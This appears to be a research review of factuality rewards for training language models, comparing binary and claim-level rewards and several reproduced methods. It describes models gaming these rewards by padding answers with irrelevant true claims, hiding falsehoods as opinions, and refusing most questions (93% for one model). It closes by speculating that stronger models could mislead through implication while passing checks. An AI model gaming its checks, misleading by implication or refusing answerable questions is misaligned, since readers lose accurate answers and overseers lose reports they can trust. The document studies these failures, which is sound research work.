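*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) scores each answer as a whole instead of splitting it into claims. The reward is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the documents retrieved for it, and 0 otherwise. A single wrong date therefore reduces the reward to 0, extra true statements don't increase it, and "I don't know" receives 1.

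On Qwen3-8B, this binary reward lowered the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% for a VeriScore reward. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judges general helpfulness, the score barely changed with the binary reward (54.7 to 53.9) but fell to 42.2 with VeriScore. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims stayed almost the same (8.8 to 8.6), so a reviewer would have less than half as many claims to check and lose almost no correct ones.

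The comparison may be unfair to claim-level rewards, because the paper describes no relevance term in its VeriScore reward. The binary reward also checks for contradictions instead of support, so an invented detail that no document mentions will pass. The gains may not carry over to other set-ups. *Only Say What You Know* tried both rewards on the same Qwen3-8B and measured $F_1@K$, which also gives credit for detail. The average was 65.6 before training, 65.2 with the VeriScore reward and 65.8 with the binary one. On Llama-3.1-8B, each reward added about 6.5 points.

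### Raising the score without being more accurate

Suppose a model makes ten claims about Mara Lind and the evidence supports eight. The two errors are the year of her PhD and the move to Toronto. The table shows how various changes affect the first term of the Meta reward.

| Change to the answer | Supported | Claims | $S/(T+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 10 | 0.73 |
| Add ten true claims about the history of Uppsala | 18 | 20 | 0.86 |
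| Replace "in 1998" with "in the 1990s" | 9 | 10 | 0.82 |
| Delete the move to Toronto | 8 | 9 | 0.80 |
| Turn the move into an opinion | 8 | 9 | 0.80 |
| Write only "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ten claims about Uppsala double the length of the answer and leave both errors in place, yet they raise the score more than deleting an error does. The model could also replace a false claim with an opinion, such as "Toronto was the natural place for a chemist of her gifts". VeriScore skips opinions, so this raises the score as much as deleting the claim does, although readers will still conclude that Lind went to Toronto.

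A short calculation shows which claims are worth making. If a new claim has probability $p$ of passing, the expected value of the first term becomes $(S+p)/(T+2)$, which is an improvement exactly when

$$p>\frac{S}{T+1}.$$

At a score of 0.73, the model gains by adding a statement that is almost certain to pass and loses by adding a specific detail with a 60% chance of passing. The chance a detail needs to be worth including rises with the score, so at 0.9 even 85% is too low. Some of this caution is welcome, but the formula gives a trivial fact the same credit as an important one.

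The relevance term can't rule out padding either, because it is worth at most 0.1 and the ten claims about Uppsala add 0.13. Experiments are needed to find out whether models exploit this in practice.

### What trained models have done

In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and offered many correct facts about immigration law instead. The researchers then trained the model with different combinations of the three terms.

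| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The answers with the highest precision were the ones GPT-4o ranked lowest. The researchers read these answers and found general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Only the reward differed between these runs, so this is the best evidence that training itself leads models to make irrelevant claims.

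The evidence that this training makes models vaguer is weaker. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that their VeriScore-trained model wrote high-level, trivially true statements where the binary-trained one gave details, but they give examples without counting how often this happened. Their own binary reward led to very short, uninformative answers when they set a low penalty for drifting too far from the original model, a penalty that training normally includes.

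In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for the average truthfulness of its claims, as estimated by a small scoring model. On questions based on Wikipedia, precision rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but the model said less, and recall, measured against a target of 32 supported claims, fell from 66.1% to 36.9%.

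To remedy this, they build a checklist for each training question. They sample eight answers from the original model, extract the claims and keep the important ones that Wikipedia supports. The reward then also depends on how much of this checklist the new answer covers. Recall recovered to 68.1%, but precision fell back to 55.2%, losing more than half of its earlier gain. The checklist penalises omissions, which an ordinary claim check doesn't detect, but only omissions of facts that the original model could already state.

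Refusals are easiest to see in KnowRL, a method for short questions. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tested it along with four other methods. KnowRL's reward for the answer is 2 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 1 if the model refuses. A model with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ if it answers, so refusing gives a higher expected reward when $p$ is below two-thirds.

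The model released with KnowRL refused to answer 93.0% of 500 hard factual questions, up from 10.2% before training. Its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, even though its right answers fell from nine to two, because the measure leaves out refusals. The score therefore makes the model look more knowledgeable than it is. But wrong answers also fell, from about 440 to 33, so an overseer might reasonably prefer the trained model.

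None of these studies reports a model moving false content into opinions or other statements that the extractor skips, though the arithmetic implies that this is possible.

### Five methods, reproduced

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of these five methods. It includes Meta's reward, under the name FactGRPO, and two methods that learn from answers scored in advance. The researchers first rebuilt each method as its developers had described it, and none reproduced in full. FLAME, which learns from preference pairs, made biographies more accurate, but its developers' claim that it did so without reducing helpfulness didn't hold up.

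They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the results on four common test sets. No method significantly outperformed the untrained model overall. Two did much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, with FactGRPO losing about 18 points of accuracy and FAITH about 25. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but only because it answered in a few words. FactGRPO made one significant gain, 1.7 points of $F_1@K$ on biographies after a filter had removed irrelevant claims. That gain was no longer significant when the researchers recalculated the target $K$ with a newer set of models.

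Irrelevant claims that the evidence supported appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. Given a prompt for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model produced a statement that it had no information about him, followed by a general description of what garden designers do. This answer came from a run without the relevance term and scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points across the methods that give long answers.

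There is little evidence that the reward taught the model to do this. The untrained model had the habit too, and the other methods that answer at length made such claims in up to 46% of their biographies. The filter removed an average of 1.4 supported claims from each of the untrained model's biographies and 1.1 from each of FactGRPO's. On more general questions, it removed 4.0 for the untrained model and 4.4 for FactGRPO. Amatya and colleagues show that the reward rises with the number of irrelevant claims, which gives the model an incentive to add them, but the model hardly responded to that incentive in their training run.

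That FactGRPO run lasted only 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number, and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The reward stayed almost flat throughout. This result therefore doesn't refute Meta's reported gain of 23 points, which came from much longer training. Every comparison on the common test sets also used the same 8-billion-parameter model, with one run per method.

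The filter exaggerates the drop in precision. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of claims by hand, and where they agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of the filter's "irrelevant" labels. Biography precision also depends on the source used to check the claims. Using Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered it by about 20 points for the methods that answer at length, while no training method changed it by more than about 7 points.

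### Do the repairs work?

A relevance term is the simplest fix, and Meta's experiments support it. Adding it to the precision term raised the preference rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by less than two points. But the preference rate fell to 45.7% when the researchers gave detail more weight, so the terms need to be balanced carefully. Amatya and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the relevance term in their shorter run.

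Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, try to remove worthless claims before the check counts them. Their program gives each claim $c$ a weight based on how surprising it is, given a set $H$ of statements that would be true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists":

$$w(c)=-\log P(c\mid H).$$

It then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another, so "Lind is a chemist" and "Lind is a scientist" can't both count. It also includes a yes-or-no judgment of relevance, because surprise alone wouldn't stop a model from reciting immigration law.

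To test this, Core trained two models to write biographies full of obvious or repeated claims, then compared their ordinary FActScores with their scores when only the claims its method selected were counted.

| Biographies | FActScore | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |

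Obvious claims from GPT-2, a 2019 model with very little knowledge, easily outscored an ordinary biography from a much better model. Core corrects this convincingly, but Jiang and colleagues tested it only for scoring finished texts. They acknowledge that Core may not stop every kind of gaming, and a model trained against it could learn to make claims that Core's surprise model overrates.

Another weakness of claim-level rewards is that the verifier makes mistakes, and training then reinforces them. FARCA, a method from Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, reduces the influence of doubtful verdicts. It checks a claim, removes the most relevant sentence from the evidence and checks again. If $\Delta$ is the change in the verifier's score, on a scale from −1 to 1, the verdict gets the weight

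$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta-0.16)/0.2}}.$$

Suppose the score for the claim about Lind's PhD from Uppsala falls from 0.9 to −0.4 when the program removes the sentence about her degree. Then $\Delta$ is 1.3 and the weight is almost 1. If the score falls only to 0.86, the verifier was probably not relying on that sentence, and the weight is about 0.35. FARCA also applies each verdict only to the words that expressed the claim, so the model isn't penalized for a correct claim beside a false one.

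On two 3-billion-parameter models, FARCA beat the strongest earlier method by an average of about two points on four short-answer tests. Removing the reliability weights for one of the models lowered the score by 0.9 points. The improvement is modest, and FARCA doesn't address padding, because a true but irrelevant claim with clear evidence behind it would get nearly full weight.

Calibration-aware generation, the method in *Only Say What You Know*, uses VeriScore to label training examples instead of as a reward. VeriScore rates each step of the model's reasoning, and a program marks the step as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer so that it depends only on reliable steps. After training on these examples, a model labels its own reasoning steps and leaves the ones it considers unreliable out of its answer. The average $F_1@K$ rose from 61.5 to 71.8 on Llama-3.1-8B,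 and from 65.6 to 69.1 on Qwen3-8B.

The complete method also shortened the answers of three Qwen3 models by 56 to 63%, which would save a reviewer a lot of time. The labels could also show the reviewer where the model was uncertain. But VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the main test results, so any systematic error in VeriScore could have affected the labels and inflated the results.

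### Keeping one check out of training

The obvious safeguard is to evaluate the model with a check that wasn't used in its training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues partly did this by training with their own fast version of VeriScore and testing with the original, which uses different models to extract and verify claims. They describe this as partial evidence that their model hadn't simply adapted to one checker. It can't be more than partial, because both versions look for the same kind of claim and skip the same kinds of statement. They also had no human validation.

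A held-out check is most useful when it measures something the training reward does not. GPT-4o's preferences did this in the runs that rewarded only precision and detail. Adding the detail term raised the claim score, but the preference rate fell, which showed that the answers had become worse. Once the reward included a relevance term, the preference rate was no longer fully independent of the reward, even though a different model judged relevance during training.

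For reports, a developer could keep one test out of training, such as a check that events are in the right order or a search for omitted facts. The test becomes less independent each time the developer uses it to choose between training runs, because the chosen run scored best partly by happening to suit the test. People who read a random sample of answers avoid many of the checker's blind spots, but the same problem arises if the developer uses their verdicts to decide which model to keep.

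### Would stronger models learn to mislead?

The failures in these studies are crude. Most of the models have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and anyone reading their answers can easily spot a refusal or a lecture on immigration law. The worry for oversight is that a stronger model would learn to pass every check and still mislead readers, by arranging true claims to suggest something false. This is an inference from how the rewards work, and none of these studies tested it.

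The inference also requires an incentive to mislead from outside the claim-level reward, which gives the same score to a fair text and a misleading one if both contain the same claims. That incentive could come from a judge that prefers a striking story or a user who wants a particular conclusion. If the model states outright in the biography of Lind that a fraud inquiry drove her away, the claim check lowers its score. If it just mentions the inquiry immediately before the move, it keeps the full score and still pleases a judge that likes drama. Training on both signals would then teach the model to leave out the false statement but still imply it.

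This seems plausible to me as an account of the incentives, but it says nothing about how quickly a model would find the strategy.
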